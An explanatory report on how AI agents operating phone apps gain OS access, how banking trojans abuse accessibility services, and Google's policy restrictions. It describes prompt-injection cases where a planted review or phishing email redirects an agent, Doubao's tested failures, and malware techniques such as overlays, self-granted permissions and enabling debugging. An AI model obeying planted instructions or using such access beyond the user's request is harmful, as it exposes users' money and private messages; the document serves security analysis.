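# Who should control the operating-system access that phone-operating AI agents need

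## What an agent needs in order to operate a phone

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by operating the apps on a phone, choosing the steps itself. It needs access that phone operating systems withhold from ordinary apps, because software that can read a banking app's screen and press its buttons can also steal from the account. Google and Apple, which control the two main phone operating systems, have taken different approaches to deciding who may have this access. Phone makers, app developers and regulators also have an interest in the decision.

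Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide for developers, gives a typical request: "Reorder the groceries I bought last week." The agent opens the supermarket's app, which is its target app, and takes a screenshot. It finds the button for past orders and taps it. It then takes a screenshot of the next screen, finds last week's order in a list and taps that. If the yoghurt has sold out, the app may offer substitutes that the agent could not foresee, and the agent has to read those too before it can go on to the delivery slot and the checkout.

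A phone-operating agent alternates between two operations, however long the task. Screen reading means obtaining what another app displays, as a screenshot or as a structured list of its text and buttons. Input injection means sending taps, swipes or text to another app as if the user had made them. Screen automation means using these two operations to complete a task through an app's ordinary interface. A major advantage of screen automation is that it doesn't require the app's developer to cooperate. Google tells developers that an assistant can operate their apps without any extra work from them.

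The drawback is that the agent sees more than its task requires. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the Doubao assistant, points out that an agent booking a ticket this way also sees anything else that appears on the screen, such as a notification of a private message.

### The sandbox

A phone's security design exists to prevent both operations. Android borrows a technique from Unix systems, which use user IDs to separate people who share a computer. It gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, enforces this separation, which is called the sandbox. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, apps cannot interact with each other by default, and an app that tries to read another's data fails because its user ID lacks the privilege. An attacker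 generally has to compromise the kernel to break out of a properly configured sandbox.

Android restricts input in a similar way. According to the Android Open Source Project's file defining the system's permissions, an app without special permission can deliver taps and key presses only to windows in its own process. So a grocery agent that the user installs like any other app can neither see nor operate the supermarket's app, even if the user wants it to.

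### Routes around it on Android

If Android's sandbox had no exceptions, blind users couldn't use software that reads other apps aloud, and programmers couldn't test what they build. Android therefore makes exceptions, and an agent can use several of them.

| Route | What the agent can see | What it can do | Who can grant it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | Other apps' text and buttons as a structured list; screenshots, except of protected windows | Tap, swipe, enter text, press Back or Home | The user, in settings | The user, in settings; the service can also switch itself off |
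| Screen capture | A live picture of the display or of one app | Nothing | The user, afresh for each session | The user, at any time |
| Debugging connection to a computer | Screenshots and the structured list | Tap, swipe, enter text | The user, in the developer settings | The user, by switching debugging off |
| INJECT_EVENTS | Nothing by itself | Send input to any window | Whoever signs the system software, normally the phone maker | The phone maker, through a system update |
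| System-run virtual display | Screenshots of target apps on a hidden display | Tap, swipe and enter text in those apps | The phone maker, by preloading the assistant, and then the user, in a dialog | The user, by taking over; the phone maker, through an update |
| Structured integration | What the target app's function returns | What that function does | The target app's developer, and the user who picks the assistant | The same two |

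An accessibility service is an Android component, built for disabled users, that can read other apps' screens and act in them. Google's *Create an accessibility service* gives the screen reader TalkBack and voice control systems as examples. According to Google's reference page *AccessibilityService*, only the user can switch a service on, and it can then fetch the contents of a window as a tree of text and controls, take screenshots, send gestures to the touch screen and trigger system actions. The same page restricts these services to helping people with disabilities, but developers also use them to build automation tools such as Tasker and assistants that read the screen for context, according to droidcon's tutorial *The Android API That Can See Everything* (2025). For an independent developer, an accessibility service is the only way to get both screen reading and input injection without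 a cable or a contract with a phone maker.

Screen capture would let an agent see the screen and tell the user where to tap, but not tap for them. According to Google's *Media projection*, Android has supported screen capture for recording and casting since version 5, and since version 14 users can share a single app without its notifications. The controls have also tightened. Fora Soft's *How To Implement Screen Sharing To Your Android App* describes a new consent prompt for every session and a status bar marker that lets the user stop the capture. Android 15 also ends captures when the phone locks, and one developer complained on the Google Issue Tracker that this change had seriously hurt an app for presenting from a phone. An agent that relied on screen capture would also stop when the phone locked.

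The developer of a target app can protect a window from screenshots by setting a marker called FLAG_SECURE on it. An accessibility service that tries to take a screenshot of the window then gets an error, and ordinary captures show black. The marker does not protect the tree of text and controls, which an accessibility service fetches separately. System software can hold a permission to capture protected windows. However, Zou and colleagues found that the marker blocked the Doubao assistant's screenshots, even though the permissions they list for the assistant include one to capture secure video output.

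The Android Debug Bridge (adb), a debugging connection, lets a program on a computer take screenshots of a phone and send taps to it. The user must first open the developer settings, turn on debugging and approve the computer. Adb is better suited to research than to everyday tasks such as grocery shopping. Some agents, including AutoGLM and Mobile-Agent, have relied on adb or accessibility services.

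The INJECT_EVENTS system permission lets an agent send touches and key presses to any window on the phone. It doesn't let the agent read the screen, so the agent needs another way to do that. The Doubao assistant, built into the Nubia M153 handset, combines it with READ_FRAME_BUFFER, which gives access to the image on the screen. Zou and colleagues call the whole set of permissions "God Mode" and warn that anyone who compromised the agent would in effect control the entire device.

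A system-run virtual display gives the agent narrower access. The operating system runs the target app on a second screen that exists only in memory, and the agent can receive screenshots of that screen and send input to it. Only assistants preloaded on the phone can use Google's version, Computer Control.

With structured integration, the agent doesn't use the screen. The supermarket app's developer writes a function, such as one that repeats an old order, and offers it to assistants. The agent calls the function and sees only the reply. Android has a permission for acting inside other apps, EXECUTE_APP_ACTION, which it grants only to the assistant the user has selected. The agent can then do only what developers choose to offer, which may be little. According to Zou and colleagues, the developers of large apps such as WeChat and Taobao resist outside agents partly because an agent skips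 the recommendations and advertisements that earn them money.

### Permission levels

Android assigns each permission a level, which largely determines whether a user can open one of these routes. Google's *Permissions on Android* describes the levels that matter to ordinary apps. A normal permission carries little risk, and the system grants it automatically when the user installs the app. A runtime permission covers private information such as location or contacts, and the app has to ask for it in a pop-up. A special permission covers something more powerful, such as drawing over other apps, and the user turns it on in the settings. Other permissions come with a role. If the user makes an app the phone's assistant, for example, the app receives the permissions for that role.

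Privileged permissions, in the broad sense, rank above these. No user can grant them, and only software installed or signed by the platform owner or the phone maker can hold them. The platform owner is the company that controls the operating system, and the phone maker builds the handset and its system image. *Android permissions for system developers*, from the Android Open Source Project, describes Android's two levels of privileged permissions.

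At Android's "privileged" level, the phone maker must preinstall the app in a particular folder of the system software and list each permission it receives. If the app requests a permission that the list neither grants nor denies, the phone will not start. Later updates to the app cannot add permissions to the list. At the "signature" level, the app must carry the same cryptographic signature as the operating system. INJECT_EVENTS, which covers both touches and key presses, is a signature permission. *Add INJECT_KEY_EVENTS permission*, a later change to Android's code, created a weaker version for key presses alone and opened it to privileged apps as well. INJECT_EVENTS remained at the signature level.

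Phone makers normally sign the system software on their phones, according to the Android Open Source Project, so a company such as ZTE or Samsung can give INJECT_EVENTS to its own app. Google's compatibility rules, set out in Android Open Source Project's *Permissions*, require makers to grant privileged permissions only to preinstalled apps on an explicit list, but those apps can come from anyone. The guide for system developers advises against preinstalling other companies' apps with privileged status but acknowledges that the practice is common. An AI company can therefore get deep access to Android phones through a deal with a manufacturer, without users having to change a setting.

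Accessibility services fit this scheme badly. A signature permission protects them, but the operating system holds it, to stop any other app from connecting to the service. The app that supplies the service needs no special signature, and the user only has to turn the service on. An ordinary user can therefore give an unknown developer's app most of what INJECT_EVENTS allows, plus a view of the screen, through a switch intended for disabled people, but cannot give INJECT_EVENTS itself to even the most trusted app on the phone.

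Apple's iOS also isolates apps, but it offers third-party apps no comparable way to read and operate one another. This difference already existed in 2013, when *A11y Attacks*, by Jang, Song and colleagues, examined four operating systems. Android, Windows and Ubuntu had accessibility libraries that outside developers could use to build their own tools. The nearest equivalent on iOS was a private framework for automating the interface.

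### Malice, deception and error

Access of this kind can do harm in three ways, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Input Injection* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists more than a dozen malware families that press buttons through Android's accessibility services. These presses can take money from a victim's PayPal account, and the banking trojan Cerberus uses them to grant itself more permissions. Jang and colleagues had already explained why this works. An operating system asks for consent by showing a dialog and assumes that a person presses the button, but a program that can inject input can press it too.

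An honest agent can do the same damage if somebody deceives it. One way to do this is prompt injection, which is text planted in content an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the language model inside the agent receives the user's request and the words on the screen in one stream, with no dependable boundary between them. In the grocery example, a product review might contain text instructing any assistant that reads it to add a gift card to the basket and send the code to a stranger. Zou and colleagues showed that cruder tricks also work by getting the Doubao assistant to open counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail. In another test, it followed a phishing link in an email, and when the link failed to open, it copied the address into a browser and visited the site.

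An honest agent can also make mistakes when no one is attacking it. It might misread a quantity and order twelve bunches of bananas, or pick the order from the week before last. In several of the same researchers' tests, the Doubao assistant misidentified buttons and links. Asked to forward the latest message to a contact, it forwarded one containing a verification code without checking first. It completed roughly 75 percent of low-risk tasks on the MobileSafetyBench benchmark. These researchers were proposing a rival design, and most of their case studies are single demonstrations, so the studies show that such failures happen in a commercial product but not how often users would encounter them.

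Vetting developers is a reasonable defense against malicious ones, but it does very little about a reputable agent that has read a poisoned review. Asking the user to confirm each payment would catch the banana purchase and probably the gift card purchase. It is much less effective against malware that can press the confirm button itself.

### Who could control access

Jang and colleagues concluded that no single component of an operating system has all the information it would need to police accessibility features. The assistive program, the operating system and the target app each have to make their own checks. Different people stand behind each of these, and others have influence from outside the phone:

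- Users switch accessibility services on and off and answer permission dialogs. Android Open Source Project admits that people often choose badly when a prompt comes at the wrong time or without enough context. On company phones an administrator can decide which accessibility services may run.
- Platform owners, here mainly Google and Apple, decide which routes exist and at what permission level.
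- Phone makers sign the system software and choose which apps come preinstalled with privileged permissions.
- App stores can refuse to distribute an app. Google Play makes developers justify their use of accessibility services, as droidcon warns its readers.
- App developers can hide windows from screenshots, block automated input or offer functions for agents to call. They have no reliable way to tell an agent's taps from a person's, according to Zou and colleagues, so an app that defends itself against malware tends to block honest agents too.
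- Independent certifiers could test agents and vouch for them, and the operating system could admit only those that pass. The same researchers propose a registry that would issue each agent a cryptographic identity, though they would have operating-system vendors and phone makers help to run it.
- Regulators can order a platform owner to open a route to competitors, or set conditions on its use.

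## How banking trojans turned accessibility services into an attack tool

A banking trojan is malware that poses as an ordinary app to steal from the victim's accounts. Years before the trojans described here appeared, academic researchers showed what a criminal could do with an accessibility service.

### Two early demonstrations

Jang and colleagues ran their tests on Windows 8.1, Ubuntu 13.10, iOS 6 and Android 4.4. They assumed the attacker controlled one ordinary program with access to the accessibility library but no other special privilege. They built twelve attacks, eleven of them new, that got past defences including the Android and iOS sandboxes. On Windows, their program pressed the eye-shaped button that reveals a hidden password, then took a screenshot. On iOS 6, a program could record a passcode as the user entered it and later use it to unlock the phone. The researchers warned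 Apple in May 2013, and by August Apple had removed the flaws that let an app send touches and take screenshots.

Android checked input more thoroughly than the other three systems, because the user had to switch each service on. But once a service was on, nothing further limited what it could do. The researchers' test app had no network permission, yet it could send stolen data out by operating Gmail. It could also change system settings and install other apps.

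The paper traces these weaknesses to a conflict between compatibility, usability and security. Operating-system companies wanted assistive tools to work with every app, including apps whose developers had never thought about disabled users, so they built standard buttons and text boxes that respond to an accessibility tool's request just as they respond to a touch. On Android, both trigger the same function. A blind person can therefore use any app made from these standard parts, but a banking app cannot easily refuse a press that did not come from a finger. Developers who wanted stricter rules had to build custom controls, which took a lot of work.

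Assistive tools also have to be easy to install, since the people who need them may struggle to use the device until the tool is running. So Windows, Ubuntu and iOS 6 let any program act as an assistive tool without authorisation. Stricter checks would have stopped some malware, but they would also have made things harder for disabled users or stopped the tools from working with some apps.

The attacks played out on the screen, so a user who was looking would notice buttons moving and windows opening. Jang and colleagues pointed out that malware could avoid this by waiting until the phone was in a pocket.

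*Cloak and Dagger*, a 2017 paper by Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, showed that malware could hide its actions by combining an accessibility service with a second Android permission, SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW. This permission lets an app draw over other apps, and Facebook Messenger and many music players used it for floating controls. An app with only this permission can show the user a false picture but cannot follow how the user responds. An accessibility service alone lets an app press buttons, but the user sees the result. An app with both can display one thing while doing another underneath. At the time, Google automatically granted the drawing permission to apps from its Play Store, so an attacker only had to trick the user into switching on the accessibility service.

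The team tested this on 20 people who believed they were helping to test a new security mechanism. Each participant did two tasks, both with and without an attack, in random order. In one task, they tapped through a short tutorial with three buttons and then watched a 20-second video. During the attack, their taps landed on Android's real settings underneath and switched on the accessibility service. While the video played, the app installed a second app with every permission and disguised it as a Google parental control tool. In the other task, participants logged in to Facebook with a test account, and the attacking app captured the password with a false login box.

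None of the 20 participants suspected anything. Two noticed glitches during the login, caused by bugs in the prototype, but assumed they were harmless. Even after the researchers told them the app was malicious and let them inspect the phone, nobody worked out what it had done.

The sample was small, and the participants may have been less careful because they were using someone else's phone with none of their own money at stake. But they all came from a research institution and included doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so they were probably better informed than most phone users. Only five of them could correctly explain what an accessibility service was.

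Fratantonio and colleagues also examined 4,455 top apps on the Play Store and found 24 that used an accessibility service. None was purely for disabled people. Most were security apps, such as password managers and antivirus programs, so users had some reason to believe an antivirus app needed this access. The Play Store approved the researchers' test app within a few hours, even though it requested both permissions and could download and run further code.

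### A SharkBot theft, step by step

Cleafy, which sells fraud detection to banks, discovered the SharkBot trojan in October 2021. Its analysts identified 22 targets, including banks in the UK and Italy and several cryptocurrency services. At first the criminals relied on sideloading, or installing an app from outside the platform's official store. By February 2022 SharkBot was on Google Play, posing as an antivirus app, as Segura and Govers reported in *SharkBot*, their analysis for the security company NCC Group. Together, the Cleafy and NCC Group analyses cover a theft from beginning to end.

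The attack begins with the fake antivirus app. A victim might find it in the app store or receive a link from an acquaintance whose phone was already infected, because SharkBot could automatically reply to incoming messages. The app that Segura and Govers examined had over 1,000 downloads, and some of its reviews contained fake praise. According to The Hacker News (2022), the security company Check Point later reported as many as seven such apps, with more than 15,000 installations, mostly in Italy and the UK, before their removal.

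Next, the app needs the accessibility service. In the samples that Cleafy studied, pop-ups repeated the request until the victim accepted. The version on Google Play was only a small installer. It used its access to download the full trojan, press the buttons that installed it and switch on a second accessibility service for it. The full trojan shows no icon. It gets its other permissions, including access to text messages, by pressing the button on each consent dialog as soon as it appears.

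SharkBot also uses the service to detect which app is open. When the victim opens a targeted banking app, the trojan can cover it with a fake login page and send whatever the victim types to the criminals. This technique, called an overlay attack, gets around one of Android's protections. Android withholds the contents of password boxes from accessibility services, but it cannot protect a password typed into the criminals' own page. SharkBot can record other text directly from the real app. The criminals also learn the account's balance, its security checks and whether it can send instant payments, which helps them plan the transfer.

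If the bank sends a one-time code by text message, SharkBot can intercept the message and hide it from the victim.

SharkBot automated the transfer itself, whereas trojans such as TeaBot needed a criminal to enter and authorise each payment by remote control. Once the victim had logged in to the real banking app, the criminals' server sent SharkBot a list of taps and text entries. The trojan carried them out in sequence, filling in the payment form and sending the money to a mule, whose account the criminals used to receive stolen funds. Segura and Govers noted that somebody had to tailor the list to each bank and maintain it, which they thought was probably one reason few Android trojans used the technique.

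### Why the bank sees an ordinary payment

A thief who steals only a password has to log in from another device. The bank can notice the unfamiliar device and ask the customer to register it before any money moves. SharkBot avoids this check by operating the phone the customer has already registered. It uses the bank's genuine app after a genuine login, and the payment order reaches the bank the same way as the customer's own payments. Cleafy describes such fraud as happening "inside a trusted session, using a known device".

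A one-time code doesn't help much either. It is supposed to prove that whoever is making the payment has the customer's phone, but the trojan is running on that phone. The banking app may not detect anything unusual, since Android's standard buttons respond to an injected tap as they would to a touch.

Banks can still examine how the customer appears to be using the app, such as typing rhythm, and can stop a payment if its size or recipient is unusual for that customer. Cleafy assumed that SharkBot's developers were trying to defeat these behavioural checks, but did not establish how often they succeeded. Another trojan, Herodotus, used against people in Italy and Brazil, imitates human behaviour to avoid detection, according to ThaiCERT's *Android banking malware "Herodotus" mimics human behavior to evade detection* (2025).

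### Authenticator codes and encrypted messages

Some services have moved from text messages to authenticator apps, which generate codes on the phone itself. This stops a thief who can only intercept text messages, but the code still has to appear on the screen. Fratantonio and colleagues had already warned that an accessibility service could open Google Authenticator and read the codes. ThreatFabric's *Exposing Crocodilus* (2025) describes a trojan that does this. It records all the text that apps display and what the victim types, and it has a command for copying the codes shown in Google Authenticator.

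Crocodilus lets a criminal operate a victim's phone remotely behind a black screen with the sound off, so the phone appears to be asleep while the criminal uses the banking app. To steal cryptocurrency, the trojan displays a warning that the victim must back up their wallet's key within 12 hours or risk losing access. When the victim opens the real wallet to look up the key, Crocodilus copies it from the screen. Anyone with the key can empty the wallet from any device.

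The first Crocodilus campaigns mainly targeted Spain and Turkey. ThreatFabric's *Crocodilus Mobile Malware* (2025) reports that by June 2025, criminals were advertising the malware on social networks and had extended it to more European countries and South America. They had also added a feature that creates entries in the victim's contact list, so that a call from the criminals can appear under a name such as the bank's support line, as The Record's *Crocodilus malware adds fake entries to victims' contact lists* explains. Since Android 13, Google has tried to keep sideloaded apps from getting accessibility access, but according to SC Media, Crocodilus's installer gets around the restriction.

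Sturnus, which ThreatFabric described in November 2025, applies the same kind of screen reading to private conversations. WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram can use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. But the recipient's phone has to unscramble the message to display it, and an accessibility service can then read the text without breaking the encryption. Sturnus starts collecting text whenever the victim opens one of these apps, and it obtains contacts, whole conversations and new messages as they appear.

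Blocking screenshots would not stop this. ThreatFabric's *Sturnus* (2025) explains that the trojan can stream a live picture of the screen but can also work from the structured list of text and buttons alone. This second method uses little data and doesn't trigger the usual screen-capture indicator.

Sturnus also uses its access to prevent its own removal. When the settings page where the victim could revoke its administrator rights opens, Sturnus navigates away from it.

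ThreatFabric considered Sturnus fully functional but still in development or limited testing. It had found few samples, and the campaigns in southern and central Europe were short. Its analysis therefore shows what the trojan can do but is little evidence of how many people's messages criminals have read.

### Trojans that use AI

In September 2026, researchers at the security company Zimperium described RatHat, a trojan that uses an AI model to navigate the phone. Arntz (2026), in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*, explains that the model receives the accessibility service's description of the screen and decides where to tap or scroll. A legitimate phone agent follows the same loop to reorder groceries. *First Android malware discovered to use Google Gemini* describes PromptSpy, a similar trojan that the security company ESET found. PromptSpy sends Google's Gemini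 model a list of everything on the screen and receives step-by-step instructions.

SharkBot's fixed lists of taps needed maintenance for each bank. A model that can interpret an unfamiliar screen could remove much of that work and cope when a bank redesigns its app. According to Arntz, RatHat is also harder for security software to recognise by fixed rules because its route varies. But the published descriptions don't show that RatHat steals more successfully than trojans without AI. It still uses false login pages to capture passwords and codes, much as SharkBot did.

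Once the victim enables RatHat's accessibility service, the malware also uses it to turn on Android's wireless debugging. It then connects to the debugging service from the phone itself, without a cable or a second computer, which lets it run commands outside the normal app sandbox. It can then record where the victim touches the screen and work out the PIN from the positions, even where Android hides the PIN from screen readers. A hidden program can reinstall the app after the victim deletes it.

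Two other trojans from 2026 work similarly. Malwarebytes' *ToxicPanda 2.0 can take over your Android phone and banking apps* (2026) reports that ToxicPanda 2.0 tries to automate wireless debugging, and The Hacker News' *New TZRat Android Malware Silently Hijacks Phones and Streams Victims' Screens* (2026) describes how TZRat uses an accessibility service to gain persistent debugging access. Android has separate switches for accessibility and debugging so that the user can decide on each, but a trojan with accessibility access can turn on debugging itself.

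Criminals also use AI to sort what they steal. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* that ArcticRAT uses the Grok model to pick security codes out of stolen messages. Godfather Tech profiles victims to find those with the most money, according to The Hacker News' *Android Malware Targets 182 Banks and Uses AI to Find Victims* (2026).

### The scale of the problem

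Zimperium's *Mobile Banking Heist* (2026) covers 34 active families of banking malware that the company tracked during 2025. These families targeted 1,243 financial apps across 90 countries, and the number of financial transactions driven by Android malware rose by 67 percent in a year, according to Zimperium figures cited in BriefGlance's *Silent Heist* (2026). Zimperium's later *Android Bankers* (2026) describes four campaigns that together targeted more than 800 banking, cryptocurrency and social media apps.

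Zimperium sells protection against mobile malware, so it has a commercial interest in the size of the threat. Its app figures count the apps whose users criminals have prepared to attack, whether or not anyone loses money. Even these counts can vary for a single trojan. *ToxicPanda 2.0 Blocks Google Play as Android Malware Targets 349 Financial Apps* (eSecurity Planet, 2026), which covers Zimperium's research into the trojan, gives 349 apps in 16 countries, while *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps* (Muncaster, 2026) gives more than 140.

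Police reports come closer to measuring the harm than lists of targeted apps do, because they record actual losses. Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau received more than 100 reports of unexplained online bank transfers between September and 21 November 2026, with losses of over NT$17.42 million, according to anoni.net's *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026). Investigators examined some of the victims' phones and found a fake video app that had installed a trojan with accessibility access. They did not link every case to the trojan, and in some cases the thieves had logged in from unknown devices.

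### Why a user's consent does not separate the two

Accessibility libraries provide three basic capabilities, and trojans use the same ones as assistive software.

| Capability | Use in assistive software | Use in a trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Notice when the screen changes | Announce a new message or dialog | Detect that the victim has opened a banking app |
| Read other apps' text and buttons | Read a bank balance aloud | Copy the balance, a security code or a private message |
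| Press buttons and enter text | Make a payment at the user's spoken command | Make a payment to a mule |

The same action can be legitimate or criminal depending on who asked for it. MITRE ATT&CK lists entering text into other apps as an attack method and notes that password managers do the same thing to fill in logins.

Jang and colleagues proposed narrowing the access by creating separate permissions for reading other apps and for controlling them, arguing that a screen reader needs only to read. A trojan with only the reading permission could not make transfers as SharkBot does, but it could still steal messages as Sturnus does or copy authenticator codes as Crocodilus does. People who cannot use their hands would need tools with both permissions, and so would many blind people who want their software to press the button it has just read out. A trojan could pose as one of those tools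 and request both.

The researchers also suggested letting developers mark sensitive buttons so that accessibility tools could not press them. That could stop SharkBot from pressing a bank's payment button, but it would also stop a customer who relies on voice control, unless Android could recognise trustworthy tools.

Android instead relies mainly on the user to decide which service to trust, and criminals have learned to influence that decision. In the Taiwanese case, tutorial screens kept appearing until the victim turned on the accessibility permission. RatHat uses a false excuse about a network restriction or an offer of money. Criminals can subscribe to Oblivion RAT, a ready-made trojan with close copies of Android's accessibility settings pages, according to Zimperium's *Extended Rapid Response* (2026). A stronger warning might make some victims stop, but it would also appear to every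 disabled person setting up a tool they need, and criminals can write instructions for getting past it.

Android receives the same consent from a blind person setting up TalkBack, a shopper who wants an independent developer's agent to reorder groceries, and a SharkBot victim who thinks they are installing an antivirus program.

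## Google's restrictions on accessibility services

Google can restrict apps' use of accessibility services in two ways. It runs the Google Play store, so it can refuse to distribute an app that misuses them. It also develops Android, so it can change the operating system to stop an app from using them, wherever the user got the app. Google first tried to impose restrictions through the store, but backed down within about a month.

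### The 30-day warning in 2017

In November 2017, Google emailed developers whose apps used an accessibility service for something other than helping disabled people. According to the email, which SiliconANGLE (2017) quoted, they had 30 days to show how their apps helped users with disabilities, remove the service or withdraw the apps. Otherwise, Google might remove their apps from Google Play.

The warning affected some popular apps. *Google Reconsidering Accessibilty Crackdown for Android Apps* (Ramel, 2017) lists the password manager LastPass, the automation app Tasker and Universal Copy, which copies text that other apps don't let the user select. These apps used the accessibility service to work around missing features in Android. One plugin, for example, used it to detect unread notifications.

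Critics also attacked the rule itself. The blog post *Google’s Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services* (2017) complained that Google had not defined "disabilities". PhoneArena's *Google to remove apps that use Accessibility Services* asked why Google would leave genuine accessibility apps in the store if the access was so risky, since their users faced the same danger. This is a fair point, because an app's purpose doesn't change what the access lets it do. But restricting the access by purpose reduces the number of apps that request it, and people who rarely see such a request may think harder before accepting one.

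In early December, Google emailed developers to say it was pausing the deadline while it evaluated "responsible and innovative uses of accessibility services". The email, which Android Police (2017) published in full, invited developers to explain how their apps benefited users and told them to explain to users why the app needed each accessibility capability. Google never seems to have carried out its threat, according to heise online's *Android 17* (March 2026).

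### Declarations and a label in 2021

In 2021, Google tried again, this time dividing apps into two groups without banning either. Developers can declare an app an accessibility tool if its main purpose is to support people with disabilities. To do so, they set the isAccessibilityTool label in a file that describes the service, then tell Google which disabilities the app serves and send a video of it in use. Google's help page for the policy, *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, lists screen readers, Braille systems and switch- or voice-based input as examples.

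Antivirus programs, password managers, launchers, automation tools and assistants cannot use the label. They can still use an accessibility service, but since November 2021 their developers have had to declare why the app needs it and get Google's approval. The app must also show a separate notice explaining what data it reads and why, and the user must actively agree. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* predicted that some apps would drop innovative features as a result. It also noted that Android already had other ways to do much of what developers had used the services for.

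The new rules made honest developers more open with their users, but criminals can make false declarations. The SharkBot malware was on Google Play, disguised as an antivirus app, about three months after the declarations began. Its developers may not have had to make a declaration, because the requirement covered only apps built for Android 12 or later, so the case doesn't prove that a false one fooled Google's reviewers.

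### The ban on autonomous use

In October 2025, Google announced a rule aimed much more directly at phone agents. Since 28 January 2026, the rule has barred apps on Google Play from using an accessibility service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions".

Google described the ban as a clarification of existing rules, but its 2024 help page had no section on automation. That page excluded assistants and automation tools from the accessibility-tool label but did not ban them from planning their own actions. The 2026 page keeps the earlier definitions and consent requirements and adds the ban. It also requires automated actions to have a "narrow and clearly understood purpose", permits scripts whose steps a person has fixed in advance, and exempts verified accessibility tools.

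| App | Can it use an accessibility service under Google Play's rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A script that opens a podcast app and presses Play whenever the user connects headphones | Yes, with a declaration and the user's consent | A person has fixed the trigger and the steps |
| A password manager that fills in a saved login | Yes, with a declaration and consent, if no narrower Android feature will do | It has a narrow purpose and doesn't plan, but it isn't an accessibility tool |
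| A general AI assistant that reorders groceries | Not to choose and carry out the steps | It plans its own actions, and its main purpose is not disability support |
| An AI helper for blind users that operates apps for them | Yes, if it is a verified accessibility tool | Its autonomous actions serve its core purpose of helping disabled people |

Google permits fixed scripts, but an agent that works out its own route through the supermarket's app is not following one. This makes it difficult for a developer to argue that the grocery assistant doesn't "initiate" anything because the user makes the request. A harder case would be an app in which an AI model writes a script, the user approves it and the phone repeats it without changes. Google allows a "human-defined script" but doesn't explain whether a user's approval makes a script human-defined.

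The exemption for accessibility tools appears only on the help page. The policy wording in Google's *Preview* of the change bans autonomous use without mentioning an exception, then refers developers to the help page for guidance. A developer of an AI helper for blind users therefore depends on guidance that Google could change.

Google justified the new ban by warning that autonomous apps can change settings without permission, bypass Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. But the same policy separately prohibits changing settings without permission, bypassing privacy controls and using the interface deceptively. The ban also stops an agent that does exactly what its user asked.

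A better argument for banning agents from planning actions through accessibility services is that even an honest developer cannot show Google's reviewers every action an agent might take. A reviewer can read a fixed script and see what it will do, but an agent's steps depend on the request, the model and whatever appears on the screen, which might include text from an attacker. The ban doesn't affect Google's own channel for preinstalled assistants, Computer Control, which doesn't use accessibility services.

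### Disabled users and general assistants

A general voice assistant might help people with motor impairments more than it helps anyone else. Ordinary voice control may require them to speak a separate command for every button, whereas an agent could carry out the whole task after one request. On its help page, Google nevertheless rules out a voice assistant that "targets a large user population", even if it helps some people with motor impairments. An app qualifies only if its primary purpose is to support disabled people.

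The test is strict because if some benefit to disabled users were enough, the developer of nearly every voice-operated agent could claim the exemption, since many people with motor impairments find speaking easier than tapping. Google also expects developers of real accessibility tools to spend most of their user research on the difficulties that people with particular disabilities face. A specialist product may therefore suit its users better than a general assistant with voice input.

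Google Play's rules disadvantage disabled people who would prefer a mainstream assistant, perhaps because it uses a better model or their family can help them with it. The rules prevent such an assistant from operating apps through an accessibility service, even when its user has the same need as someone with a specialist tool.

An exempt specialist agent can misread a button or follow a planted instruction just as a general agent can, and a blind user may be less likely to notice the mistake. Google accepts this risk for people who need the help, but not for people who would just find it convenient.

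### Apps from outside Google Play

The ban on autonomous use is a Google Play policy. Google can suspend an app that breaks it or close the developer's account, but a developer who distributes an agent from a website has never agreed to the store's policies. Google can limit that agent only by building restrictions into Android or into Play Protect, its malware scanner, which also checks apps from outside the store.

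Since version 13, Android has blocked sideloaded apps from getting accessibility access by default. According to Bayton's *Android 13 & up restricts permissions when apps are sideloaded*, the same restriction can apply to reading notifications and drawing over other apps. The user can override the block in the app's settings. Google recommends doing so only if the user trusts the developer, and acknowledges that a legitimate app for disabled people might need the access. A disabled person who gets such an app from outside a store therefore has to override the block before using it.

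The block has missed malicious apps and stopped legitimate ones. Android distinguishes store apps from sideloaded apps partly by the method another program uses to install them. SecurityWeek's *Dropper Service Bypassing Android Security Restrictions to Install Malware* describes how criminals learned to imitate a store's method. In the bug report *Installed apps cannot access notifications and Accessibility APIs on Android 13+*, a user of F-Droid, a store for open-source software, complained that Android had blocked a version of the app Gadgetbridge from reading notifications, although the user could grant the same access to a copy from Google Play.

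Google has also added protections against scammers who coach their victims by phone. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) reports that, during a call, Android prevents users from sideloading apps, granting accessibility access or switching off Play Protect.

### Developer verification

Google's newest system-wide requirement is that developers verify their identity with Google and register their apps, or users will lose the normal way of installing them. The requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for Google Play and six other stores. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google will extend it to every country from January 2027 and then, over several months, to every source of apps. Google says registered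 apps already account for more than 99 percent of Android installs. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing government identification.

Users will still be able to install unregistered apps through a deliberately slow process that Google calls the advanced flow. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, describes the steps:

1. The user turns on developer mode and confirms that nobody is coaching them.
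2. The user restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection a scammer might be using, and unlocks it again.
3. After a day's wait, the user confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
4. The user can then install unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely, although Android still shows a warning for each one.

Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, argues that scammers depend on urgency and that the wait gives victims time to think. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, cites a poll of Android Authority readers in which 82 percent called the process overkill or said it made Android less open. Readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are more likely than most people to sideload apps, so the poll is a poor guide to wider opinion.

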